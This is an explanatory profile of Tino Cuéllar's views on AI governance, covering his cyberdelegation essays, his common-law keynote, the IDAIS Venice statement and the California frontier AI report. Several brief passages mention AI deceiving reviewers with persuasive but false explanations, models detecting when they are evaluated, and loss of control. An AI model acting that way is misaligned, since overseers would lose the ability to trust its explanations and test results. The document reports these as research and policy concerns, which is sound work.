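# Tino Cuéllar's views on AI governance, from legal scholar and judge to Anthropic executive

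## What did Cuéllar argue about AI as a scholar and judge?

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, known as Tino, is an American scholar of administrative law and a former justice of the California Supreme Court. In August 2026 he became the first chief global affairs officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. By then he had been writing about artificial intelligence for a decade, at first while he was a judge. His early work was about what happens to a government agency when its officials let a computer program make decisions for them.

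Cuéllar was born in Matamoros, Mexico, and grew up mostly along the US–Mexico border. Stanford Law School's profile, *Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar*, lists a first degree from Harvard (1993), a law degree from Yale (1997) and a doctorate in political science from Stanford (2000). He began his career at the US Treasury under President Clinton, taught law at Stanford, and led White House teams on justice, public health, immigration and regulatory reform in President Obama's first term. At Stanford he also directed the Freeman Spogli Institute, which houses the university's research on international affairs. He sat on the California Supreme Court from 2015 to 2021 and kept teaching during that time. He then left to lead the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy research institution, according to At the Lectern's *Former Justice Cuéllar takes new corporate AI position*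 (2026).

Cuéllar's field is administrative law, which covers how government agencies make rules and decisions and how courts review them. An American court can strike down an agency's action as "arbitrary and capricious", so agencies have to give coherent reasons for what they do. Much of the field concerns delegation, as when legislatures hand decisions to agencies or agency heads hand them to their staff. Cuéllar asked what changes when the staff hand decisions to software.

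Two more terms come from a later debate. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths from an AI-aided weapon or loss of human control over AI. Cuéllar's early work dealt with simpler systems, namely expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, and neural networks trained for a single task.

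### Handing government decisions to software

Cuéllar's main early work on the subject is his 2016 paper "Cyberdelegation and the Administrative State". He uses "cyberdelegation" to mean relying on computer programs to make government decisions. He asked readers to "imagine a series of sleek black boxes" that could hold a cogent conversation with an expert (quoted in Bailey 2016, *Robo-Bureaucrats*). In December 2016 he restated the argument in a series of essays for The Regulatory Review, a University of Pennsylvania publication.

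In *The Surprising Use of Automation by Regulatory Agencies* (2016), Cuéllar wrote that the case for automation starts with the limits of human officials, who carry biases, misjudge probabilities, miss patterns in their own data and run out of time. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, faced pressure to test more than 80,000 chemicals but relied heavily on slow, costly animal tests to judge pesticides. It had begun to model toxicity by computer instead, and was developing a "virtual liver". Software might do an administrator's work for less money, or filter out a known bias. It might also do things that no official could, such as predicting how criminals will adapt to a new rule against money laundering. Cuéllar expected agencies to face pressure to automate from contractors with products to sell, lawyers who attack arbitrary decisions and civil society groups that want predictable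 ones.

Cuéllar's most telling example was software that the Department of Veterans Affairs introduced in 2013 for disability claims. Veterans filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms, and the program calculated a level of disability, from zero to 100 per cent, from the answers alone. Human "raters" had previously decided the level. Decisions came faster, but the program could not detect exaggeration, and according to Bailey it consistently awarded more than the raters had.

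The raters could still override the program, but in 2014 they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of 1.4 million rating decisions. That could mean the program was right nearly every time, or that the raters had stopped checking. The newspaper reporting that Bailey draws on makes the second explanation more likely, since managers pressed raters to accept the output and each override went to a supervisor. The software officially supported a human decision, but in practice it was making the decision, although nobody had formally delegated that power to it.

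In *Preparing for Cyberdelegation and Its Risks* (2016), Cuéllar considered what an agency loses when it delegates decisions to software. Somebody has to tell the program what to maximise, and people who agree on a broad aim, such as safe food at a reasonable cost, seldom agree on the details. An official who designs economic sanctions makes political trade-offs, and a program does too, but its trade-offs are hidden in the analytical technique its designers chose. He also doubted that designers should remove every departure from textbook rationality. People tend to give one person's story more weight than a table of statistics, and he thought this habit might be connected to empathy and to the ability to explain a decision to the public.

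Cuéllar also worried about security. If the Environmental Protection Agency gathered more data and let programs choose its enforcement targets, pollution might fall, but the country might become more vulnerable to hackers, who could corrupt the regulatory process or even damage industrial infrastructure. Agencies had no good way to quantify that danger, and he feared they would therefore leave it out of their calculations.

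The part of the argument closest to administrative law is about the reasons agencies give for their decisions. Suppose a program decides which foreign food plants the few available inspectors visit. An importer who asks why will not get a carefully reasoned answer, because the program cannot produce one. Responsibility becomes divided between the agency's leaders and the software's designers, and neither can fully account for the result. The arrangement is also hard to reverse, because staff who rely on the program lose the expertise they would need to work without it, and recovering that expertise is expensive.

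Cuéllar conceded that agencies already gave the public few chances to take part, which weakens his case. Opaque software looks worse when compared with an official who gives honest reasons than with one who decides on instinct and drafts the reasons afterwards. He answered that automation would "complicate what little deliberation does occur". This is plausible, but he did not show it.

He proposed remedies in the last essay of the series, *Deciding Whether Software Will Eat the Bureaucracy*. Since *Morgan v. United States*, American courts have mostly declined to ask how an official reached a decision, or who actually made it. Cuéllar suggested loosening that rule so that a court could check whether a named official had recognised the risks of relying on a tool too opaque to understand fully. He also wanted courts to compare an agency's stated reasons with the technique it actually used.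 For example, a law that lets an agency freeze assets above a fixed threshold of suspicion doesn't necessarily let it use an algorithm that keeps redefining the threshold as new data arrive. Finally, he urged agencies to try different ways of keeping humans in the loop. The raters in the veterans' case were in the loop all along, which shows that this last remedy can achieve little by itself.

The same question now arises for AI systems that help govern other AI systems. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) uses administrative law to find a principled way to decide which tasks people should hand over. The paper starts from two of the same worries, that the humans in charge may not understand the AI's decisions and that delegation may cause governance to lose its legitimacy.

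### How far the agencies had gone by 2020

The 2016 argument rested on a handful of examples. Cuéllar and three coauthors looked for the rest in *Government by Algorithm* (2020), which he wrote with David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho of Stanford and Catherine Sharkey of New York University. Because it is joint work, the report shows what he was willing to put his name to, not his views alone. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, commissioned it.

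The team searched 142 of the most significant federal departments, agencies and sub-agencies, excluding the military and intelligence services, for any use of machine learning, including tools still in planning or on trial. They found 157 uses at 64 agencies, or 45 per cent of those they examined. The computer scientists on the team rated only 12 per cent of the uses as highly sophisticated. Agency staff had developed just over half of all 157. In a brief that September, *AI's Promise and Peril for the U.S. Government*, Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020) called federal AI "uneven at best, and problematic and perhaps dangerous at worst", and credited technologists inside the agencies, rather than contractors, with many of the most compelling tools.

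One of the detailed case studies covers disability benefits at the Social Security Administration. A person whose claim is denied can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who is an agency official, then go to an appeals council and finally to a federal court. The system handles enormous numbers of claims and has long backlogs, and judges with similar caseloads grant benefits at very different rates.

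The agency tried software at several points in this process. One tool grouped similar cases so that the same adjudicator could handle them in a batch. Another predicted which claims were likely to succeed, so that staff could move those forward and perhaps spare the claimant a hearing. A third, called Insight, scanned draft decisions and flagged probable mistakes, such as saying a claimant could do jobs that didn't fit the limitations the judge had found.

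Cuéllar's earlier worry applies less to Insight than to the veterans' software, because Insight checks reasons that a human has written and leaves the award to the human. Predicting which claims will succeed is more worrying, since a claim that the software ranks low waits longer, and the claimant may never learn why. Engstrom and colleagues suggested that when an agency adopts any kind of tool, it should set aside a random sample of cases for people to decide without it, and compare the results. At Veterans Affairs, this test would have shown whether the raters were agreeing with the program or merely deferring to it.

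Cuéllar returned to the subject with Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago. *Artificially Intelligent Regulation* (Cuéllar and Huq 2022) defines its title term as any arrangement in which an algorithm either defines a legal norm or guides how people carry it out. The definition covers companies as well as agencies, since a regulated firm may use a learning system to comply. Cuéllar and Huq's account of whether the result is good puts power and democratic control ahead of accuracy. They argue that it depends mainly on whether the people in charge use AI merely to shore up existing hierarchies or build it into legal frameworks that they have designed and evaluated for the public's benefit.

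### Courts as the first regulators of AI

Most AI is in private hands, where the law of agencies does not reach. Cuéllar discussed private AI in a keynote address at Columbia Law School, published as *A Common Law for the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Common law is the body of rules that judges build up case by case, mainly on contracts, property and torts (wrongs, such as negligence, for which an injured person can sue). Cuéllar argued that it already regulated AI, contrary to what people in Silicon Valley liked to say. If someone relies on a car's autopilot and hits a pedestrian, a court will have to decide whether the reliance was reasonable, whether or not a legislature has passed an AI statute.

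Cuéllar called the common law a "backstop" and a first draft of regulation, "however imperfect". He expected it to matter because judges can adapt loose concepts, such as reasonable care and foreseeability, to new machines without waiting for legislation. He also thought it shapes what people believe they owe each other outside the courtroom, and how regulators frame their problems. He accepted that agencies might sometimes need to write rules as well, but he opposed using a vague idea of innovation to justify overriding tort law while judges were still working out the law.

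Judges cannot assess whether a decision was reasonable if nobody can explain how it was made. Cuéllar's answer was a standard, "relational non-arbitrariness", for decisions made by AI systems or by people with their help. It must be possible, in principle, to defend the decision as non-arbitrary. The system must convey to the human some of the complexity of the analysis and the competing values. The process must also let at least some of the people involved in the decision, or affected by it, deliberate about it further. The explanation need not be complete, and he warned against letting the burden of explaining decisions outweigh the benefit of making them. The word "relational" reflects his shift in focus from what one decision-maker thinks to what a network of people can examine and debate.

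*State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case, shows what the standard would require. A trial court had used a commercial risk score in sentencing, although neither the defendant nor the court could see how the software produced it. The state's supreme court allowed this if a written warning came with the score. Cuéllar doubted that such a warning led to meaningful deliberation about the algorithm's design or data.

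He also saw that an explanation can be convincing but false. In 2019 the US Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the record suggested a different motive. Cuéllar compared this to an AI system that pursues one objective while separately optimising its explanation to persuade whoever reviews it. He did not say how a court would detect such a system. This is a gap in the proposal, because a standard built on explanations works only if courts can test them.

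### Two opinions on duty and harm

Cuéllar was deciding duty-of-care cases as a judge in these years. The two below address when a company must act to prevent harm that reaches people through someone else, though neither is a ruling on AI.

He wrote the court's opinion in *T.H. v. Novartis Pharm. Corp* (2017). Twins alleged that they had developed autism because their mother took a generic version of terbutaline, an asthma drug, during pregnancy. Novartis had made the brand-name version but sold its rights in 2001, six years before the alleged injury. Federal rules required generic makers to copy the brand-name label, so any defect in the original warning carried over to the copies, and only the brand-name maker could fix it. The court concluded that this control over the warning gave the brand-name maker a duty to warn. Bradley Arant Boult Cummings reported in *California Supreme Court Recognizes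 "Innovator Liability"* that the justices unanimously agreed that brand-name makers owe a duty to people who take the generic drug. They split 4–3 on whether the duty survives a sale of the rights, with Cuéllar in the majority.

Agneshwar and Wiesner (2018) write in *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corp.* that nearly every other court to consider these theories had rejected them. The second holding is harder to defend, because a company that has sold a drug can no longer change the label but may end up paying for its successor's failure to do so. The majority answered that the old company remains liable only for injuries foreseeably caused by deficiencies that were in the warning before the sale.

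Cuéllar dissented in *Hassell v. Bird* (2018). A lawyer, Dawn Hassell, had won a defamation judgment against a former client over reviews on Yelp, and the trial court ordered Yelp, which was not a party to the suit, to remove them. The California Supreme Court threw out that order by 4–3. Nair (2018), in *Fewer Remedies In Calif. For Targets Of Defamatory Reviews*, explains that the majority did not agree on the reason: three justices relied on section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for their users' posts, while a fourth relied on Yelp's right to due process. Cuéllar did not think that section 230 let a platform disregard a valid court order of this kind. But as the lawyer Paul Alan Levy noted, his dissent did not ask the court to uphold the order outright. He would have sent the case back for a closer look at whether the order could properly bind Yelp.

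Goldman (2018), in *The California Supreme Court Didn't Ruin Section 230 (Today)*, thought it was too early to lament the injustice to Hassell because she had not yet tried to enforce the injunction directly against the reviewer. That is a fair point about the facts, but it doesn't address what a victim should do when the author of a post ignores the court or cannot be found.

The Novartis case also illustrates the standard complaint that regulation by lawsuit comes slowly and only after somebody is hurt. The alleged injury dates from 2007, and the December 2017 ruling settled only that the claim could go forward, with the facts still to be proved. Cuéllar's keynote does not answer this complaint directly. The best reply one can build from it is that a ruling binds more people than the parties, so after 2017 every brand-name drug maker selling in California had a reason to fix its labels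 before anyone sued. In *Data-Informed Duties in AI Development*, a paper from the same symposium, Pasquale (2019) wanted judges and regulators to start defining who is responsible for what while the technology was young. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the complaint's premise that law has to be made fit to withstand new technology.

These replies work for harms that recur, because later victims benefit from earlier lawsuits, but they help much less when a single occurrence would be disastrous or would leave no defendant able to pay for the damage.

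### Catastrophe and loss of control

The risks Cuéllar discussed in these years were arbitrary or unexplained decisions, blurred responsibility, weak cybersecurity, lost expertise and weakened public debate. Neither the 2016 essays nor the 2019 keynote describes a scenario in which AI causes mass deaths or escapes human control.

In *Deciding Whether Software Will Eat the Bureaucracy*, Cuéllar made two points that AI safety researchers also make when they argue that advanced AI could slip out of control. He wrote that once software could rewrite much of its own code, people would find it harder to foresee the long-term consequences, including "unexpected rapid growth of analytical capacity". He added that the better machines become at pursuing the goals people give them, the more it matters how people state those goals. He drew a milder conclusion than the safety researchers, that government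 needs lawyers and policymakers who understand the technology.

Cuéllar went a little further in the keynote, warning that heavy reliance on AI for whole classes of decisions "may introduce systemic safety and security problems" that neither markets nor elections would reliably correct. He compared the difficulty to climate change, where each party's incentives work against the common interest and people were late to understand the consequences. A footnote cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known book-length case that AI could lead to human extinction. The cited pages are from the chapter on how to control a superintelligent machine, but Cuéllar used them only to support a remark about maximising a single goal. He had certainly met people who held the stronger view. In his acknowledgements he thanked Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and now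 Anthropic's chief executive, as well as Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who were better known for criticising the harms AI was already doing.

He also described two possible futures in that address. In one, AI improves gradually and the world stays recognisable. In the other, the next decade or two bring abrupt change, with machines making many major decisions almost unaided and labour markets changed beyond recognition. He declined to predict which would happen, and said the outcome depended partly on whether computers would learn to simulate ordinary human conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about a year after he left the bench.

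## What did he say about catastrophic risk while he led Carnegie?

Cuéllar led the Carnegie Endowment from late 2021 until July 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) announced his departure and credited his tenure with new expertise on AI and an office in Palo Alto. Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy, so its scholars' papers on AI are evidence of those scholars' views. The evidence for Cuéllar's own views is his speeches and a handful of texts, most of them co-written or co-signed. The main texts on catastrophic risk date from 2023 onwards, after ChatGPT came out.

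### The race with China

In 2023 Cuéllar and Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie scholar who studies China's AI policy, published "AI Is Winning the AI Race" in Foreign Policy. Much of the American debate was about whether the United States would stay ahead of China. According to the magazine's introduction to the issue, they thought this might be the wrong question. They wanted policymakers to ask how the United States could make "catastrophic AI-related accidents in interactions with China" less likely.

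The issue's lead essay, by Paul Scharre, likened the competition over AI to the nuclear race and set out a strategy for winning. The two positions are partly compatible, since Scharre also wanted regulation and a country can try to prevent accidents without giving up its lead. But they differ on what counts as success. A government that cares only about its lead has a reason to deploy systems before it understands them, and to see any talks with its rival as a concession. If it also worries about accidents, it has a reason to talk while it competes, because a failure on either side could hurt both. However, talks need a willing partner, and each side may suspect the other of using them to catch up.

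An accident between rival states is only one kind of catastrophic risk. It could happen with ordinary software if a commander trusted a faulty warning, without any machine escaping human control.

### A scientific panel modelled on the IPCC

On 27 October 2023, days before the British government hosted the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park, Cuéllar and six coauthors proposed an international scientific body for AI. The coauthors included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (2023) took its inspiration from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had argued for the idea eight days earlier in the Financial Times, in *We need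 an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023).

The panel would regularly assess what AI systems could do, how fast they were improving and what safety and security risks they posed. It would track possible technical and political remedies and give "estimated timelines for technological milestones". Where experts had no agreed way of measuring something, the panel would help produce one. It would leave other questions about AI to other bodies.

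The panel would have no power to regulate or make policy, and would begin as a "purely fact-finding exercise". In Suleyman and Schmidt's version, it would gather the science and do no research of its own, according to Global Relay's *Global debate on AI regulation gathers pace with call for international panel*. The seven authors left some hard practical questions for later, including who would pay for the panel and how it would stay out of political fights.

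Cuéllar had compared AI to climate change in his 2019 keynote, so the IPCC model suited him. But the model has a limit, since decades of IPCC reports have not been enough to make governments cut emissions quickly. The proposal's authorship is another reason for caution, because Suleyman and Amodei were both running companies that built advanced AI, and companies can easily accept a panel that protects their intellectual property and cannot regulate them. The proposal does give a practical reason for that protection, which is that companies would then feel able to share detailed information.

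Something similar to the proposed panel followed, though no government set it up in this form. After Bletchley, the UK government commissioned a scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 independent experts from over 30 countries worked on the latest edition, according to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and they left out policy recommendations, as Cuéllar and his coauthors had wanted. Governments are more involved than in the 2023 plan, which stressed independence from politics. The UK's notice on the *International AI Safety Report* lists an advisory panel with representatives nominated by the 30 nations invited to Bletchley, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The report also covers a wider range of social harms than the plan did. But it brings together existing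 research, so it does not provide the confidential exchange with companies that the seven authors had hoped for.

### The Venice statement

The most alarming text with Cuéllar's name on it comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings where Chinese and Western scientists and policy experts issue joint statements. Bengio and three other prominent computer scientists, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first meeting in 2023.

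Cuéllar signed one of the first four IDAIS statements, the one from Venice. He is not among the 32 Shanghai signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. His Carnegie colleague Dan Baer signed both statements. For the fifth meeting, Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names four signatories and mentions numerous others, so it is unclear whether Cuéllar signed.

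| Meeting | Main subject of the statement | Did Cuéllar sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated safety research and governance | No |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines for AI development | No |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency preparedness, safety cases and verification | Yes |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people or escape control | No |
| London, April 2026 | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Not established |

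In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the Venice signatories warned that losing control of AI systems that meet and surpass human intelligence, or using them maliciously, "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity", and they made three proposals.

The first was a set of agreements and institutions for emergencies. Each state would have an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. They would agree on a minimum set of measures, such as registering models, reporting incidents, preparing contingency plans and setting tripwires (warning signs agreed in advance). Countries could eventually enforce these measures by making access to their markets depend on compliance.

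The signatories also wanted developers to prove that their most capable models are safe. Models below a set capability threshold would need only limited testing. For models above it, developers would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to use. The signatories asked for a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. Independent auditors would check the developer's claims, and states could require outside experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment. Monitoring would continue after release, because AI systems that interact with each other and with users may create risks that are hard to predict.

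The last proposal was for research on verification, or ways to check whether a developer or another country is telling the truth about its AI. Inspectors might use independent audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips. The signatories asked for global funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. The other two proposals depend heavily on verification, since a state is unlikely to restrict its own developers if it cannot tell whether a rival is doing the same.

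The statement is vague about when highly capable AI might arrive. The signatories wrote that experts think it likely "in the coming decades" and that many expect it "imminently". They wanted states to prepare whatever the timescale.

The statement is only limited evidence of Cuéllar's own views, because its wording had to be acceptable to everyone in the group. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compared the Venice meeting to the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to warn of nuclear war. Such texts get their force from the range of people who sign them, and a signatory may accept the central warning while doubting some of the remedies. Signing also doesn't show that someone helped write the text. The scientists' discussions on the first day became the basis of the statement, which they presented to policymakers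 and other experts who joined them on the second day. One of those who joined that day, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, also signed.

The statement warns of catastrophe in its opening lines, so Cuéllar almost certainly saw the warning before signing. It is reasonable to conclude that in September 2024 he thought the danger real enough for governments to prepare for it. His signature is weaker evidence that he supported every measure in the statement, and it doesn't show how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

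Another declaration from the same month is easy to confuse with this one because its signatories also called AI a global public good. GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a "global public good"* lists Carnegie officials among the signatories but does not name Cuéllar.

### Eighteen milestones and a short passage on AGI

Three months after Venice, Cuéllar and eight coauthors, including Jeff Dean of Google and the computer scientist David Patterson, published a much more optimistic paper. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) proposed 18 goals for researchers, with a prize of at least $1 million for each. They included a tool to relieve nurses and doctors of paperwork, a fact-checker for journalists and a scientific breakthrough that would help with one of the United Nations' development goals. Cuéllar is listed first, but the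 names are in almost alphabetical order, so the order is little evidence of who wrote what.

The paper criticized the "standoff between 'accelerationists' and 'doomers'" and said the truth was more nuanced. It gave about a page to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do many kinds of task as well as people or better. It said AGI deserved attention and serious study, but set it aside to focus on current and near-term systems, adding only that progress towards AGI might speed up both the benefits and the risks it described.

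The section on governance is the closest to Cuéllar's earlier work. Like his 2019 keynote, it starts from the premise that existing law already covers many uses of AI. It supposes that careful readings of existing law might handle "80% to 90%" of the policy challenges. That figure is an illustration, not a measurement, and it doesn't reflect how severe each challenge could be, so the remaining 10% to 20% might include a rare event that kills millions of people.

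Cuéllar and colleagues did want new policies for those gaps. They asked for credible safety and security testing, with backups and fail-safes, where advanced models manage power grids or air traffic. They also wanted countries to work out how the most advanced models could help adversaries carry out cyberattacks or design specialised weapons. In 2019, Cuéllar had noted that an AI system might give a convincing but false explanation, and had left that problem open. He and his colleagues now thought that techniques for examining a model's internal workings could help show whether it was lying.

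The paper and the Venice statement share some recommendations, including safety testing and monitoring after release. They differ most in the scale of harm they describe. The Venice statement describes outcomes for all of humanity, while the paper says testing could "help reduce the risk of mishaps". The two are consistent, since the paper leaves out the systems that the Venice statement is about. But they give such different impressions that neither is a reliable guide to Cuéllar's views on its own.

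### The 2026 summit in India

In 2025 Cuéllar co-led a report on frontier models for California. North Capital Forum's *Blinding Lights* describes an event where he also spoke about AI's disruptive effect on public institutions, his subject since 2016. According to the Carnegie Endowment, by February 2026 he was one of the few people who had attended all four global AI summits. Carnegie's India programme observed that the summits' focus moved from existential risks from frontier AI at Bletchley to mainly AI's real-world impact in New Delhi.

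In New Delhi, Cuéllar chaired a panel with the head of the International Monetary Fund, a deputy head of the World Trade Organization and Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo. They talked mostly about growth, jobs and inequality. Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026) has the transcript. When Teo said that AI rules could not be expected to solve social inequality, Cuéllar agreed and said that would be like trying to fix health care "just by regulating pharmaceuticals". He added that making products safe is still good and can help them spread.

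In his closing remarks, he recalled that after ChatGPT's release people had talked about the need for a new treaty or an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. "We don't talk about that anymore," he said. He thought this was "in some ways" an appropriate and mature recognition that the world already had institutions to deal with the emerging challenges. But he also called the question of how to live with AI "truly a global one", which countries could not answer alone.

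His remark about institutions is hard to reconcile with the Venice statement he had signed, which called for a new international body and, in the longer term, an international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks. He may have changed his mind, never fully supported that part of the statement, or decided that it had become politically impossible. Forster (2026) reported that on the same day the US delegation in New Delhi warned against centralised control of AI. His description of the debate was also too sweeping, because the Shanghai signatories had asked for an international body to coordinate standards and verification only seven months earlier.

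Cuéllar did not bring up mass deaths or loss of control, but this means little because he was chairing the panel, and a chair's job is to draw out the other speakers. The transcript also attributes to him the line "For me, that one word is trust", which Digital Watch lists as one of his main arguments. The line was almost certainly Teo's, since it comes right after he asked the panel for their most important takeaway and just before her answer about trust.

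### Dates and probabilities

Cuéllar does not appear to have published, in his own name, a date by which he expects human-level AI or a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The Venice statement, which he signed with others, gives a vague timing that describes what experts believe.

Cuéllar came closest to a forecast in the 2024 paper, where he and his colleagues wrote that the "best bet" was to assume that AI progress would continue or speed up. They expected researchers to reach many of the 18 milestones within three to five years. They also quoted Amodei's projection that powerful AI could let biologists and neuroscientists make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten.

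The absence of a forecast is consistent with Cuéllar's earlier work. In 2019 he described a gradual future and an abrupt one and declined to choose between them, and in 2023 he wanted an expert panel to estimate the timelines. Governments can take some precautions without settling the question. For example, a system for reporting incidents is useful whether advanced AI arrives in three years or thirty. More burdensome measures are harder to judge without an answer. Two people who put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and one in ten thousand could both have signed the Venice statement, but they would probably disagree about whether to delay a useful model for a year while outside experts examined its safety case.

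## What did the California report recommend, and what came of it?

In 2024 and 2025 Cuéllar co-led a report on frontier models for California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had asked for it when he vetoed a bill to regulate them. Within months of the report's publication, California passed a less strict law, the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of such models.

That bill, SB 1047, came from State Senator Scott Wiener and covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, describes its aim as preventing "critical harms", including cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction. Developers would have had to send safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. They would also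 have needed a way to switch those models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, says the bill would also have required safety testing and yearly third-party audits.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it singled out models by their cost and size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give people a "false sense of security", and that it would hold large models to strict standards even for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading, but he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. OpenAI had opposed the bill, and the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber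 (2024), thanked Newsom for stopping a measure it thought would have stifled innovation.

That month Newsom sought advice from Cuéllar, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college. They published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and released the final text in June as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers. Like "Government by Algorithm", the report is joint work and doesn't represent Cuéllar's views alone.

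### Tobacco, oil and the early internet

Newsom had asked for evidence, but nobody can collect data on a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The working group therefore used a broader definition of evidence that included simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries. It pointed out that we can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode.

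The report used tobacco as its example of an industry that hid what it knew. By the 1950s researchers had good evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the companies' own research confirmed the harm. The companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and lobbied successfully for a mild one-line warning on cigarette packets. Weaker federal rules also blocked states that wanted to do more. The truth came out largely through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement that cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. The group concluded that companies should have to disclose what they know about risks, and that someone independent should check it.

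The oil companies' case is closer to AI because the evidence was a forecast of future harm. A report that the American Petroleum Institute commissioned in 1968 linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues thought outside assessment would have given policymakers this knowledge much sooner.

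The internet's designers made a different mistake by building its early protocols for a small community whose members trusted each other, which left the network vulnerable when everyone else joined. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines online. It spread out of his control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. Morris was convicted, but the security flaws remained.

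The group used this episode to criticise litigation as "an inherently reactive and piecemeal process". In 2019 Cuéllar had defended judge-made law as a first draft of AI regulation without directly answering the complaint that lawsuits come too late, but in this report he put his name to that complaint. The group still gave courts a role, but it asked lawmakers to write clear rules first.

Some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies are unlike tobacco and oil firms because they already publish safety reports and invite outside testing. The group had said it wasn't accusing AI companies of the same motives. The comparison doesn't depend on motives, since even a company with honest managers knows more about its product than the public does and has money at stake.

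### How the recommendations would work

The group called its approach "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their models, so the state would rely on their expertise but enable others to check their claims.

As a first step, the group wanted developers to publish more about how they acquire training data, manage risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, test models before release and track how people use them afterwards. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers scored an average of 15 per cent for openness about their models' effects after release. The group preferred disclosure to the public over disclosure to officials alone, because journalists, academics and ordinary users often notice harms first.

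Employees may know when a published account is false, so the report also covers whistleblowers. Most existing whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may be taking a serious risk without breaking any law. The group suggested that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith reports of such risks. It also asked whether to protect contractors, which would improve accountability but cost companies more.

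Another obstacle for outside researchers is that many companies' terms of service prohibit safety research, so a tester who finds a flaw risks a ban or even legal action. The group supported a safe harbour for these researchers, like the one for people who look for security holes in ordinary software. It also wanted a way to report findings to everyone affected, since a method that gets past one company's safeguards often works on another's.

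The report proposed adverse event reporting, modeled on aviation and vaccine safety, for problems that appear only after release. Developers would have to report certain harms, and users could report them voluntarily. The agency receiving the reports would share them with regulators that had existing authority over the area concerned. The group advised starting with a short, precise list of harms so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones. The agency could add to the list later. The group admitted that people often fail to report even when the law requires it.

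All of these rules need a threshold to decide whom they cover. The group advised against generic measures of company size such as headcount, because a small firm can build an influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had done. Training compute is easy to estimate in advance but is a poor indicator of how people will use a model, so the group would use it only as a first filter. The group found thresholds based on the dangers found in testing a model or on its actual reach more promising, but nobody had yet agreed on how to measure them.

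### New evidence on weapons, and what the group left out

After the draft, the group added several paragraphs on catastrophic risk. It wrote that evidence of risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of possible loss of control over AI, had grown even since March. In April OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The final report also cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, and evidence that models can often tell when someone is evaluating them.

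Much of this evidence came from the companies, and the group wanted others to verify their claims. A company has some reason to play down such dangers, so its warnings are more credible, but a warning can also advertise how powerful a product is. The virology result is evidence of knowledge, but it doesn't establish that a novice could build a weapon.

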